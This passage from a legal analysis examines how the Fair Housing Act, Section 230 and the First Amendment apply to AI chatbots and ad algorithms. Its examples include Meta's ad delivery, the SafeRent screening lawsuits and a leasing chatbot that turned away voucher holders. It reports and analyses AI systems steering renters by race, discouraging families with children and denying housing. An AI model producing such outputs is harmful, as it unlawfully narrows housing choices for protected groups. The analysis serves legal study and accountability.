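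The targets also count impressions rather than people. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero by sex. The targets also give every ad the same weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million, so Meta could meet them while neglecting its largest ads. The 81% target for race would allow Meta to leave out 19% of ads. Using data on about 33,000 political ads, Imana and colleagues estimated that leaving out the largest 19% would exempt 78.9% of all impressions. They do not report that Meta did this, but the published results could not rule it out.

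The Justice Department accused Meta of discriminating on seven grounds, but the system corrects for only race and sex, so a housing ad that hardly any parents saw could pass. Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that the system does not account for disability or national origin, and that it can miss discrimination against people who belong to two groups at once, such as Black women.

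Court oversight was due to run through June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department. Its page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports from the reviewer, the last from October 2024. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running for housing ads since oversight was due to end, or what standard it now applies. The targeting limits in Meta's guide were still in place a month before that date, but they restrict what advertisers can choose and do not correct skewed delivery.

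Meta's treatment of credit and job ads suggests what could happen without a binding target. It voluntarily extended the system to both in October 2023, but the settlement's targets did not apply to them. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair product ad as housing, 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. When they labeled it as credit or employment, 55% to 60% did, not far below the 60% to 65% they found with the system off. The comparison used one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the voluntary version did little, so the system may never have offered much protection for lenders' ads.

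### The rulings on Section 230

Private plaintiffs have had to contend with Section 230 in court. In early 2019, Rosemarie Vargas and a white friend sat side by side and searched for housing on Facebook Marketplace using the same criteria. Goldman's *Uh-Oh, the Ninth Circuit Is Messing Again With Its Roommates Ruling* reports that the friend saw more ads for homes in places Vargas preferred, including ads that Vargas never received. This was an informal paired test, and Vargas and others sued under the FHA.

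A trial judge dismissed the suit in 2021. Goldman (2021), in *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Discriminatory Housing Ads*, quotes the judge's view that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not alleged that suitable homes were available and advertised on Facebook when they searched. A Ninth Circuit panel revived the suit in *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc* (2023). It held that Section 230 did not apply, because the suit treated Facebook as a "co-developer" of the content and was about more than publishing other people's ads.

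The panel's description of Facebook as a "co-developer" of ads it did not write makes more sense if the panel considered the choice of audience part of the content, as in the 2008 Roommates.com ruling. In that case, the site used answers to questions about sex and children to hide listings. Goldman fears that the idea opens "a Pandora's box" of exceptions to Section 230. The law firm Pillsbury likewise warned that uncertainty about algorithms could discourage companies from using them in new ways.

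The ruling carries limited weight because the panel did not publish it as precedent, so other judges in the circuit can reach a different result. One of the three judges also dissented. When the Ninth Circuit amended the decision in October 2023, the panel split the same way, voting two to one against rehearing the case.

In Liapes v. Facebook (2023), a California appeals court also refused to end a suit on Section 230 grounds. The plaintiff sued under the Unruh Act, alleging that Facebook had kept ads from her because of protected characteristics. Goldman reports that the judge in Bouck distinguished her case because she had missed ads instead of receiving unwanted ones. The renter in case A could therefore make her claim more like the one in Liapes by describing her injury as the neighborhoods the assistant left out.

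The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta under the District of Columbia's human rights and consumer protection laws. It alleges that Meta shows for-profit college ads disproportionately to Black users and public university ads disproportionately to white users. In July 2025, the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* let all of the group's claims proceed.

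Meta argued that the suit blamed it for other companies' ads. Judge Yvonne Williams disagreed, holding that Section 230 covers only harms that originate in particular third-party content. A college's ad may be harmless, and the alleged injury comes from Meta's decision to steer it toward people of one race. The injury could not have happened without the ads, but Williams held that this was not enough to trigger Section 230.

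Her reasoning is compatible with Suddeth, the ruling that protected Meta's delivery algorithms. According to that ruling, which Goldman quotes, the core wrong was that scammers had used the plaintiffs' likenesses and falsely claimed that they endorsed certain investments. Those ads would have been fraudulent whoever saw them, whereas the Equal Rights Center would have no complaint if Meta had shown the ads in its case evenly. A plaintiff in case B could use this distinction to answer the argument that landlords wrote the listings.

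Williams had to assume the allegations were true, and her order does not bind other courts. She also interpreted local laws that are in some ways broader than the FHA. The case was still pending in November 2025, when Brody described it as a model for state civil rights enforcement. He previously led the legal team that developed the case, so his assessment is not neutral.

These rulings may matter less for the general assistants in cases A and D, because their owners have little third-party content to point to.

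### Applying the settlement to a chatbot

Case B is the closest match to Meta's system. The listings app has a known set of homes, and the company can identify the users whose budgets and requirements fit each one and could treat them as that home's eligible audience. The company could then check whether the home appears near the top of the results as often for one group as for another. It would have to account for position, because a listing in 40th place technically counts as an impression but few people will scroll that far.

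Case A has no such baseline, because nobody can list the people who ought to hear about a particular Chicago neighborhood. As a substitute, Samad and colleagues suggest sending the same request without mentioning race and comparing the answers. But if those answers lean toward the ones for white people, as Liu and colleagues found with GPT-4, a company using them as its standard would be measuring how far other groups' treatment differs from white users'. The company can avoid this problem by comparing each group's answers directly with every other group's.

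Meta's method of estimating race would also cause problems in case D because it relies partly on where people live, and the borrower's address may be what changed the assistant's advice. If the company found that users it had classified as Black got worse advice, it could not easily tell whether race or neighborhood had affected the advice. Paired tests with invented borrowers who differ only in address would better isolate the effect of the address.

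The correction step transfers least well to chatbots. Meta's system balances an ad's total audience, so if too few women see the ad in the morning, it can show it to more women in the afternoon. A chatbot answers each user separately, so a Black renter who gets a poor list of neighborhoods gains nothing when the next Black renter gets a better one. A company that changed its answers according to users' race to balance the totals would also risk a disparate treatment claim. It would do better to make each answer the same whatever the user's race, and use the totals only to check whether it had succeeded.

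Limits on advertisers' choices would do little in case A, where no advertiser chooses an audience. In case B, the company could keep users' protected characteristics out of the searches its model writes. The audit of Special Ad Audiences suggests that this would not be enough, because a model can pick up the same patterns from other information.

Outside review, however, might work better for chatbots than it did for ads. Guidehouse depended on Meta's figures, while a reviewer of a general assistant could send it thousands of prompts and collect the answers independently. The reviewer would still need the company's help to test features such as linked bank accounts or memory of past conversations, and to learn which questions people actually ask. Without knowing which questions are common, the reviewer might count every prompt equally, as Meta's targets did with ads. An assistant could then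 pass on 81% of test prompts and still steer people on the few questions that account for most housing conversations.

A target for equal treatment would also need to be paired with a target for usefulness. Otherwise a company could meet it by refusing to recommend neighborhoods to anyone, a form of leveling down. Ebadolahi's minimum standards for ad systems forbid leveling down, and a settlement with a chatbot company could do the same by requiring its assistant to keep answering at least the same share of housing questions.

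## Which acts and companies the Fair Housing Act reaches

Even if Section 230 does not protect the company, a plaintiff still needs an FHA provision that applies to it. Finding one is harder when the company behind the assistant has no homes to sell or rent, as in cases A and E. The table lists the provisions a plaintiff might use.

| Section | What it forbids when the reason is a protected characteristic | Who can violate it |
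|---|---|---|
| 3604(a) | Refusing to sell, rent or negotiate, or otherwise making a home unavailable | Anyone, though only someone with a home to offer can refuse to sell or rent it |
| 3604(b) | Discriminating in the terms of a sale or rental, or in services connected with it | Anyone |
| 3604(c) | Making or publishing a discriminatory notice, statement or advertisement about a sale or rental | Anyone |
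| 3604(d) | Telling someone that an available home is unavailable | Anyone |
| 3605 | Discriminating in home loans, or in selling, brokering or appraising homes | Businesses that engage in these transactions |
| 3617 | Threatening or interfering with people who exercise their fair housing rights | Anyone |

Whether the Act covers software companies was in dispute until recently. In February 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026) that the Act "does not exclude any class of defendants". The court cited earlier cases involving insurers, a bank, a municipality and a real estate agent. The definition of "person" in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* (2015) includes individuals, corporations and partnerships. It does not include software,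 so a plaintiff has to sue the company or the people behind a chatbot.

### Steering and homes "made unavailable"

Section 3604(a) of the U.S. Code also makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a home. Steering claims usually rely on this phrase. The Act doesn't mention steering, but HUD defines it in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Discriminatory Conduct Under the Fair Housing Act* (1989). The rule prohibits restricting a person's housing choices "by word or conduct", because of a protected characteristic, in a way that tends to perpetuate segregation or discourages choices in a neighborhood. HUD's examples include discouraging someone from inspecting or renting a home, failing to mention a neighborhood's desirable features, and telling a prospective buyer that she would not be comfortable with the existing residents.

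None of these examples requires the speaker to own or list a home, so the regulation fits case A fairly well. An assistant that leaves mostly white neighborhoods off a Black renter's list has arguably failed to tell her what is attractive about them. The company would answer that a regulation can't extend the statute, and that the conversation didn't make any apartment in those neighborhoods less available.

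Human agents who steer buyers could say the same, yet courts have long recognized that they can be liable. But agents traditionally controlled which homes a buyer could see, while the renter in case A can search a listings site for homes anywhere in Chicago. A court would have to decide whether advice alone can make a home unavailable to someone who is free to ignore it.

HUD's current leadership takes a narrow view of steering. In an April letter, *AS Trainor's DCL on Neighborhood Crime Data and School Quality*, Trainor (2026), the assistant secretary in charge of enforcing the Act, called steering a form of intentional discrimination and told real estate agents that they do not violate the Act merely by discussing crime or schools. Some brokerages and listing platforms had restricted such information out of concern about fair housing law, according to the law firm Cooley's *HUD Clarifies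 Scope of Fair Housing Act's Steering Prohibition*.

The industry's lawyers see less change than the letter might suggest. The National Association of REALTORS's *FAQs on Steering, Crime and Schools* agrees that buyers should have the data, but says the Act still prohibits steering. Urbance (2026), in *Our Response to HUD's Fair Housing Letter on School and Crime Information*, concluded that the letter effectively changes nothing about how Illinois agents should talk to clients. The letter also cannot amend a regulation, and as of July 10, 2026, HUD's rules still allowed a plaintiff to prove these violations by showing discriminatory effect, without proving intent.

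An assistant that gives everyone the same school and crime figures therefore creates little risk under steering law. The risk is greater when it interprets a request for good schools or a safe area differently for different people, as some of the models tested by Samad and colleagues did.

### Services, statements and loans

Section 3604(b) covers discrimination in "services or facilities" connected with a sale or rental. A listings app that ranks apartments for renters seems to provide such a service. A general assistant is less clearly covered, because a conversation about neighborhoods may take place months before the user tries to rent, and courts disagree about how close the connection has to be.

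Of the Act's provisions, Section 3604(c), which bans discriminatory advertisements and statements, most clearly reaches companies that don't sell or rent housing themselves. In United States v. Hunter (1972), a federal appeals court applied it to a newspaper that had printed an ad for an apartment in a "white home". Courts ask how an ordinary reader would understand the words. Another appeals court described this reader in Ragin v. New York Times (1991) as neither unusually suspicious nor unusually insensitive. A plaintiff need not prove that the writer meant to exclude anyone, which matters when a model wrote the text.

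The test works badly for case A because a list of five Chicago neighborhoods expresses no preference for any race, and an ordinary reader who sees only that list will find nothing wrong with it. The discrimination appears only when someone compares it with the list another user got. The list must also concern "the sale or rental of a dwelling", but it does not mention a dwelling. HUD's rule extends the ban to all written and oral statements "by a person engaged in the sale or rental of a dwelling", and a chatbot company could cite that wording to argue that its private replies are exempt. The newspaper cases show that the statute has no such limit for advertisements, but a reply to one user is not obviously an advertisement.

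Section 3604(d) forbids telling someone, because of a protected characteristic, that a home is unavailable when it is available. A leasing chatbot would violate it by telling a mother that an apartment was taken and then offering it to a man without children. The Code of Federal Regulations also prohibits "limiting information" about suitably priced homes, which comes close to what the app in case B may be doing. The regulations protect testers even if they have no intention of moving, as the Supreme Court had already held in Havens Realty v. Coleman (1982), where a Black tester was told that an apartment complex had no vacancies and a white tester was told that it had some.

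Section 3605 is narrower than the others. HUD's rule on home loans, *Discrimination in the making of loans* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014), applies to a person or entity "whose business includes engaging in residential real estate-related transactions". Newrez meets that description when its assistant talks to a borrower. The company behind a general assistant probably doesn't, because it neither makes home loans nor sells, brokers or appraises homes. The borrower in case D would therefore have to rely mainly on credit law.

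Section 3617 of the U.S. Code, *Interference, coercion, or intimidation*, makes it unlawful for anyone to "coerce, intimidate, threaten, or interfere with" a person exercising a fair housing right. In a dispute over an apartment complex, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2019) let an interference claim proceed in a suit whose defendants included an attorney and his law office. But plaintiffs mostly use this section against threats, retaliation and harassment. A chatbot's polite list of neighborhoods doesn't fit that pattern well, and a plaintiff who can't show steering under section 3604 is unlikely to succeed by calling the same answer interference.

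### Liability for other people's conduct

A landlord can be liable for discrimination that it neither ordered nor knew about. In the leading case, Meyer v. Holley (2003), Emma and David Holley, an interracial couple, alleged that a salesman for a California real estate company had kept them from buying a house because of race. They sued the company and its president, David Meyer. The Supreme Court held that the FHA follows the ordinary rules of vicarious liability. Under those rules, an employer is liable for what its employees and agents do within the scope of their work, but a corporate officer is not liable just because he had the power to control the employee who discriminated.

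In 2016, HUD wrote the first half of that holding into its rules, which make a company vicariously liable for its agent's discrimination whether or not the company knew or should have known about it. A chatbot can't be an agent in this sense because it isn't a person, but a plaintiff can still treat its replies as the landlord's own conduct, just as she could treat a rejection letter that a computer printed.

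She can also argue that the vendor is the landlord's agent. HUD defines a "broker or agent" as any person with authority to act for someone else on any matter related to a sale or rental, including solicitations. Read literally, this covers a software company that answers rental inquiries for a landlord. The vendor's contract may call it an independent contractor, and the traditional rules that the Supreme Court applied in Meyer usually require the landlord to have the right to control the agent's work. A court could find that control in the landlord's power to set the chatbot's instructions or turn it off.

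HUD's rules also cover discrimination by vendors who aren't agents. A company is directly liable if it knew or should have known of a third party's discrimination, had the power to correct it, and did not act promptly. Landlords will find it hard to claim they didn't know when every exchange leaves a transcript. The law firm Spencer Fane's *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk* warns that anyone can now test a leasing chatbot remotely and anonymously, and that one fault can quickly generate many written records.

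The same rule might apply to a developer that keeps supplying its model to a customer after learning that the customer's leasing chatbot is turning families away, though this is speculative. HUD adopted the rule along with rules on harassment in housing, and a company's power to correct discrimination depends on how much control or legal responsibility it has. A developer can change its model or cut off the customer, but it may never see the conversations.

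### Two rulings about one screening company

Courts have examined software vendors' liability most closely in tenant-screening cases. Both leading cases involve SafeRent Solutions, formerly called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions.

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher that paid about 69% of her rent. A property manager rejected her application because of her SafeRent Score, a number between 200 and 800 that SafeRent calculated partly from credit history, without considering the voucher. When Louis offered references, the manager replied that it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". She and another applicant, Monica Douglas, alleged that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. According to their complaint, the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white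 consumers.

SafeRent argued that the FHA did not apply to it because landlords, not SafeRent, decide who gets an apartment. Kelley (2023) rejected this argument in the July 2023 *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. Sections 3604(a) and 3604(b) focus on acts and their results, she wrote, and neither applies only to people who make housing decisions. She also doubted SafeRent's account of its role. Landlords chose the minimum score, but they could not change the algorithm and did not know how it worked. If the allegations were true, SafeRent "effectively controls the decision". The federal government had supported the plaintiffs on this point, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al*. A judge approved a $2.275 million settlement in November 2024, according to Multifamily Dive, so no court decided whether SafeRent had discriminated.

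The other case began when Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her Connecticut building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, could live with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, ran his name through CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic product. CrimSAFE returned "Record(s) Found", and WinnResidential turned him down. The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which was later withdrawn. Mikhail moved in more than a year after the rejection. Arroyo sued CoreLogic, arguing that such screening disproportionately excludes Hispanic applicants.

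After a ten-day trial, a federal judge ruled in July 2023 that the FHA did not apply to CoreLogic, because the landlord made the decision. Law360's *Tenant Screener Can Be Liable Under FHA, Feds Tell 2nd Circ* (2023) reports that the Justice Department told the appeals court this was wrong. In February 2026, the Second Circuit agreed with the department on the law but still ruled for CoreLogic. A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant proximately caused the harm. The court followed a 2017 Supreme Court decision about bank lending in Miami, which meant that foreseeable harm wasn't enough and the harm had to occur "at the first step" after the defendant's conduct.

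In Arroyo's case, the rejection depended on too many of the landlord's own choices for the software company, CoreLogic, to be liable. WinnResidential decided which offenses counted and how far back to look. It had hidden the details from its on-site staff, and it could have approved Mikhail anyway. Arroyo argued that CoreLogic should have stopped landlords from searching for old records or mere charges, but the court refused to hold a company liable for failing to restrict information that it could lawfully provide. That part of the ruling helps developers, since plaintiffs will often argue that a model's maker should have built in tighter limits.

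The two rulings are easier to reconcile than their results suggest. Kelley had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations, while the Second Circuit was reviewing a judge's findings after a trial. CrimSAFE also searched only for the records a landlord specified, whereas SafeRent assessed applicants using its own secret formula. The Second Circuit left room for liability where a landlord acts as a "mere conduit" for someone else's policy, and a manager that says it cannot override a score sounds much like such a conduit.

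A leasing chatbot can resemble either screening product. If the landlord enters a rule and the chatbot applies it, the vendor will compare itself to CoreLogic. If the chatbot discourages families without being told to, the vendor looks more like SafeRent, because the landlord did not choose the policy. Chatbot vendors are worse off than both screening companies in one respect. CrimSAFE's report went to a landlord, who then made a decision, whereas a chatbot talks to the renter, who may give up before anyone at the landlord's office knows she was interested.

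### The Harbor Group chatbot

The case closest to a discriminatory chatbot reply ended before a judge could consider these arguments. Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman with a housing voucher, was interested in an apartment in Wheeling, a Chicago suburb. The complex was in the portfolio of Harbor Group, a national property manager. The AI leasing agent on Harbor Group's website told her that the company would not accept her voucher.

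Richardson complained to Open Communities, a fair housing group in nearby Evanston, which investigated for more than six months. The group examined the chatbot's statements about vouchers at over 100 Harbor properties (Open Communities, 2024). In September 2023, Richardson and the group sued Harbor, the chatbot's supplier PERQ Software, and others in federal court. They alleged that the companies had deliberately used PERQ's system to communicate a blanket ban on vouchers (Carey, 2023, *Open Communities lawsuit alleges racial, income-based housing discrimination*).

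The FHA, unlike some state laws, does not protect voucher holders as such, so the federal claim depended on race. Black people make up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area, according to Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023), so a ban on vouchers would fall mostly on Black renters.

The parties settled in January 2024. Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* describes a consent decree with separate duties for the landlord, Harbor, and the vendor, PERQ. Harbor promised not to deny voucher holders housing solely because of their source of income, and to report its voucher applications and denials in eight states for two years. PERQ promised not to supply any client with a leasing assistant whose replies violate the FHA by automatically denying housing to voucher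 holders. Both agreed to work with Open Communities on what the chatbot should tell people who ask about vouchers. Neither company admitted wrongdoing, and the parties kept any payment confidential.

PERQ's promise is the more interesting one because it extends to all its clients, so it can correct the fault for every landlord PERQ serves rather than just one. The case is less useful as a guide to legal risk. Open Communities described the chatbot as "preprogrammed", and its replies were consistent across properties, so the plaintiffs could point to a policy. Today's leasing assistants may give two similar renters different answers when nobody has adopted a policy. PERQ might also have argued, as CoreLogic did, that the rule was its client's, but this would have been difficult because PERQ's own software delivered the rejection.

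### The First Amendment defense

If the FHA covers a chatbot's answer, the company has little chance in case E of defending that answer as constitutionally protected speech. In Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations (1973), the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from printing job ads in separate columns for men and women, because the hiring practices the ads promoted were illegal. A "no children" ad likewise proposes an illegal rental.

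The argument is weaker for small buildings, where a banned ad may promote a transaction that federal law allows. The FHA lets an owner who lives in a building of no more than four units refuse families, but not advertise the refusal. The apartment in Hunter was exempt in this way, and the court still upheld the advertising ban, but that was before the Supreme Court extended substantial protection to commercial speech in 1976.

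The First Amendment is also little help in case C, where the landlord's chatbot discourages a mother and never offers her a tour. Withholding a tour is conduct, and words that carry out discrimination get no special protection. In Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006), the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign and still be a regulation of conduct rather than speech.

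Neighborhood advice is harder because it proposes no transaction. In Linmark Associates v. Willingboro (1977), the Supreme Court struck down a New Jersey town's ban on "For Sale" signs, which was meant to stop white residents from leaving in a panic. The Court accepted that integration was a worthy goal but would not let the town pursue it by keeping truthful information from people. The company in case A could argue that its list of neighborhoods is truthful information too. The renter's best reply is that the company may recommend any neighborhood it likes as long as her race doesn't change the recommendation, and a rule against unequal treatment is different from a rule about what to say.

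The company could cite Moody v. NetChoice (2024), in which the Supreme Court wrote that a platform can express itself through its choice and arrangement of other people's posts. But if the list is the company's own expression, it is hard to argue that another provider supplied it, as Section 230 immunity requires. The Third Circuit used Moody against TikTok in this way in the Anderson case.

All of this assumes that a chatbot's output is speech. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a Florida mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the company moved to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She did not rule that they never could, and she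 allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive information. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not produce an appeals court ruling. The users' right would be awkward for the company in case A to invoke, since the user is the plaintiff and her complaint is that the assistant told her too little.

### Four cases, from C to A

Case C is the easiest for a plaintiff. The landlord has an apartment to rent, and the mother asked about it. The suggestion that she would be happier near a playground concerns her children, and HUD's rules list discouraging someone from inspecting or renting a home as an example of steering. The landlord could defend "quiet and popular with professionals" as a description of the building, but would have more trouble explaining why a man with no children got three viewing times. The landlord cannot defend against vicarious liability,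 or against a claim under section 3604(c), on the ground that it never told the chatbot to discourage families. The section 3604(c) claim depends on how an ordinary reader would understand the reply.

The vendor in case C is also at risk, especially in a court that follows Kelley, because its product discouraged the mother. A developer that only sold the vendor access to a general model is further removed from the harm, because the vendor designed the product and the landlord chose to use it. Under the Second Circuit's first-step rule, that distance may be enough to end the claim against the developer.

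In case E the landlord is plainly liable for posting the ad, even if he lives in the building. It is less clear whether the company that owns the assistant "made" a discriminatory advertisement. A human copywriter who added "adults-only" to a client's ad would have made one, and the newspaper cases show that a defendant needs no connection to the property. The company could respond that it gave a draft to one person, who already knew that he wanted no children, and that the harm came from his decision to post it. That argument would be strong under section 3604(a), which depends on the consequences of an act, but it is weaker under section 3604(c), which prohibits making the advertisement.

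The user in case B has a promising claim if she can show that her national origin changed the results. The app lists real apartments, ranking them looks like a service connected with renting, and her complaint fits HUD's rule against limiting information about suitable homes. The listings company would argue that it limited nothing because she could have scrolled down. A court might compare the ranking to an agent handing a client a thick binder with the best homes at the back. That comparison is stronger when a chatbot shows fewer results, and many show only a handful.

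Case A is the hardest because every provision requires some connection to a home, and the assistant has supplied only the names of five neighborhoods. The renter would probably rely on section 3604(a) and the steering regulation. The first-step rule may be less of an obstacle than it looks if her injury is that she never heard about other neighborhoods, because the assistant caused that directly, with no landlord's decision in between. A worse apartment would be a less direct injury, since it also depended on her own choices and a landlord's. She would also have to persuade a judge that advice can make homes unavailable, and then overcome a First Amendment defense that is at its strongest here. Her claim would be stronger if the assistant then showed her listings only in those five neighborhoods, because she could name apartments it had kept from her.

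## Proving discrimination by intent or by effect

The renter in case A must prove either disparate treatment, by showing that her race was a reason for the assistant's answer, or disparate impact, by showing that a neutral policy unjustifiably harms Black renters. Nobody told the assistant to consider race, and the company may even have instructed it to treat everyone alike. No employee read her message before the assistant listed neighborhoods.

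### When race changes the answer

Most plaintiffs lack direct evidence of intent, such as a chatbot instruction to discourage families, so courts let them build a case by inference. The steps come from McDonnell Douglas v. Green (1973), a Supreme Court case about race discrimination in hiring. In the housing version, the plaintiff first shows that she belongs to a protected group, that she sought a home she qualified for, and that the landlord turned her away while the home stayed available. The landlord must then give a legitimate reason. If he does, she has to show that it is a pretext, meaning a false reason given to hide discrimination.

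If the mother in case C could afford the apartment, she should get past the first step. At the second, the landlord has to state a specific reason but doesn't have to prove it. Even stating one may be difficult if the vendor can't tell him why the chatbot never offered her a tour. He could blame chance, and she could test that by having many people with and without children ask about the unit. These steps fit the renter in case A less well because she never applied for a home. Her best evidence is the difference between her list and the list people get when they don't mention race.

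Three Supreme Court employment cases suggest that this difference could be enough, and courts often borrow from employment law when they interpret the FHA. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Court said that a characteristic caused a decision if changing only that characteristic would change the outcome. A paired test applies the same method to a model. In Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978), the department made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Court held that the department could not treat individual women according to that average, even though it was accurate. A model makes a similar generalization if it has learned where Black Chicagoans tend to live and answers a Black renter accordingly. In Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls (1991), a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead.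 The Court held that an explicit rule about sex is disparate treatment even if the employer means well.

The company would reply that people wrote the pension and lead rules, whereas nobody wrote a rule about Black renters. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of AI in general. It says that AI systems lack any intent to discriminate and calls the intent standard "unworkable, if not incoherent" when courts apply it to building or using them. It cites Chiraag Bains, who wrote for the Brookings Institution that "inanimate machines are not capable of intent".

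Their main example is a lending model that never receives the applicant's race but learns from shopping habits, bank accounts and census tracts that correlate with it. This fits case D well but case A poorly, because the renter in case A stated her race and the answer changed. A tester can detect the use of stated race from outside the model by changing one word. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* therefore goes too far, at least for stated race, when it argues that opaque models make it impossible to detect the use of protected characteristics.

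Even if a system is found to have used race, it may be unclear whose intent that shows. A company that programmed a formula to subtract points for being Black would be liable for every rejection, even if no employee looked at the applications. The developer of a language model never chose such a formula, but it did choose to send the model's answers to users without anyone reading them first. The Justice Department relied on a related theory in its 2022 complaint against Meta. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Developments in the Law*, the government alleged that Meta had "intentionally discriminated on the basis of race" through its design and use of algorithms. Meta settled, so the theory was not tested in court.

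The company in case A could also argue that the renter brought up her race because she wanted to live in a Black community, and that the assistant responded to that preference. If she had asked for that, it would be hard to call the answer discrimination. But besides her race, she mentioned only a budget and a job downtown, and a human agent who guessed at such a preference from a client's race would be steering.

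### What a company knows after an audit

Suppose a company reads an audit showing that its assistant sends Black renters to different neighborhoods than other renters, and changes nothing. A plaintiff could argue that the company now discriminates on purpose, because it knows what the assistant does and keeps offering it.

The obstacle to proving intent is Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans preference for state jobs, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. The Supreme Court held that knowing a law would hurt women was not the same as intending to hurt them. The legislature had to have acted because of that effect, not merely in spite of it. Feeney was a constitutional case about a law that did not mention sex. The renter in case A could argue that the company's knowledge is worse, because it knows its assistant gives different answers when users state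 a different race. The borrower in case D has a weaker reply because his assistant never received his race.

An audit of one version of a model is weak evidence of what the company knew about the next version. The company's own pre-release tests would be better evidence, and a plaintiff could demand them in discovery. A company that ran no tests would have none to hand over, so it could benefit from not testing, which is troubling.

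### The four steps of disparate impact

Disparate impact is the more natural claim for the borrower in case D because it does not depend on intent. The leading housing case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015). A Dallas nonprofit accused Texas of reinforcing segregation through the tax credits it awarded for low-income housing. From 1999 to 2008, the state approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed non-elderly units in areas less than 10% white, but only 37.4% in areas at least 90% white.

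The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the FHA allows claims based on discriminatory effect. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that the words "otherwise make unavailable" refer to an act's consequences, not the actor's intent. An appeals court had already ruled in 1974 that "effect, and not motivation, is the touchstone" (quoted in California Civil Rights Department, 2026). Nine federal appeals courts had accepted such claims by 1988, when Congress amended the Act but kept the relevant wording.

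A case proceeds in four steps:

1. The plaintiff identifies a policy.
2. She shows that the policy causes the disparity.
3. The defendant shows that the policy is necessary to achieve a valid interest.
4. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect.

Kennedy made the first two steps hard to meet. A plaintiff must show that a policy caused the statistical gap, and a single decision about where to put a building "may not be a policy at all". He wanted this "robust causality" so that defendants would not adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits. The Dallas nonprofit lost in 2016, when the trial judge found that it had objected to the state's use of discretion without identifying a specific policy.

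Some courts have since gone further. According to the Pro Bono Desk Manual's *Discriminatory Effect*, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, requires a plaintiff to show either that the defendant caused the disparity by changing how it enforced a policy, or that the policy made the minority group the dominant group among those affected. A renter in Houston suing a chatbot company would struggle to show either, because the company may have changed nothing and most of its users may be white. Morris-Sammons (2025), in *Pleading for Housing Justice*, objects that the search for a direct link between policy and disparity leaves out the history of segregation.

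### What is the "policy" in a chatbot?

One reply to one renter looks like the single decision Kennedy described, while the trained model is more like a policy because it answers everyone until the company replaces it. But a company could argue that "the model" is as vague a target as the discretion of Texas officials. A plaintiff would do better to challenge something narrower that the company could have set differently.

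In case D, the policy could be giving the model a user's address when it advises on mortgages. This practice applies to everyone and does not mention race. The borrower could also test causation more directly than most housing plaintiffs can, by having an expert run the same finances with and without the address. If the advice to avoid ordinary banks disappears when the address is removed, the address is clearly the cause. In case B, the policy could be letting earlier remarks in a conversation shape the apartment search. A complaint that the company failed to test its assistant would be weaker, because the lack of testing did not create the disparity.

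The company in case D would then have to justify using the address. It might argue that local house prices affect how much a person should borrow. That is a valid reason to consider the address when estimating a budget, but a poor reason to send two people with the same income, debts and credit score to different lenders. At the fourth step, the borrower could propose hiding the address from the part of the system that recommends lenders. He would need to show that the advice stayed useful, which probably requires access to the system. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Mahon Scoles, 2026) describes a fear among commentators that companies will use the proprietary nature of AI to avoid such discovery.

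Disparate impact law may also face a constitutional problem. Banks and colleagues point out that a company that compares several models and picks the one with the smallest racial gap has taken race into account. They worry that the Supreme Court, which increasingly reads the Constitution as requiring colorblindness, could strike down laws that require or even permit this. Kennedy's opinion offers some protection, because he accepted race-neutral remedies and wrote that mere awareness of race does not invalidate an effort. Hiding every user's address would be race-neutral, unlike changing answers only for Black users.

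### HUD's rule and its proposed removal

HUD first put the burden-shifting test into a rule in 2013. The rule also covered practices that perpetuate segregation. *A Home for Digital Equity*, an article in the *California Law Review*, explains that plaintiffs can therefore bring a discriminatory effects claim in two ways, by showing disparate impact on a protected group or by showing that a practice perpetuates segregation. The segregation claim suits case A, because a list of mostly Black neighborhoods can reinforce segregation even if the renter is happy with the apartment she finds.

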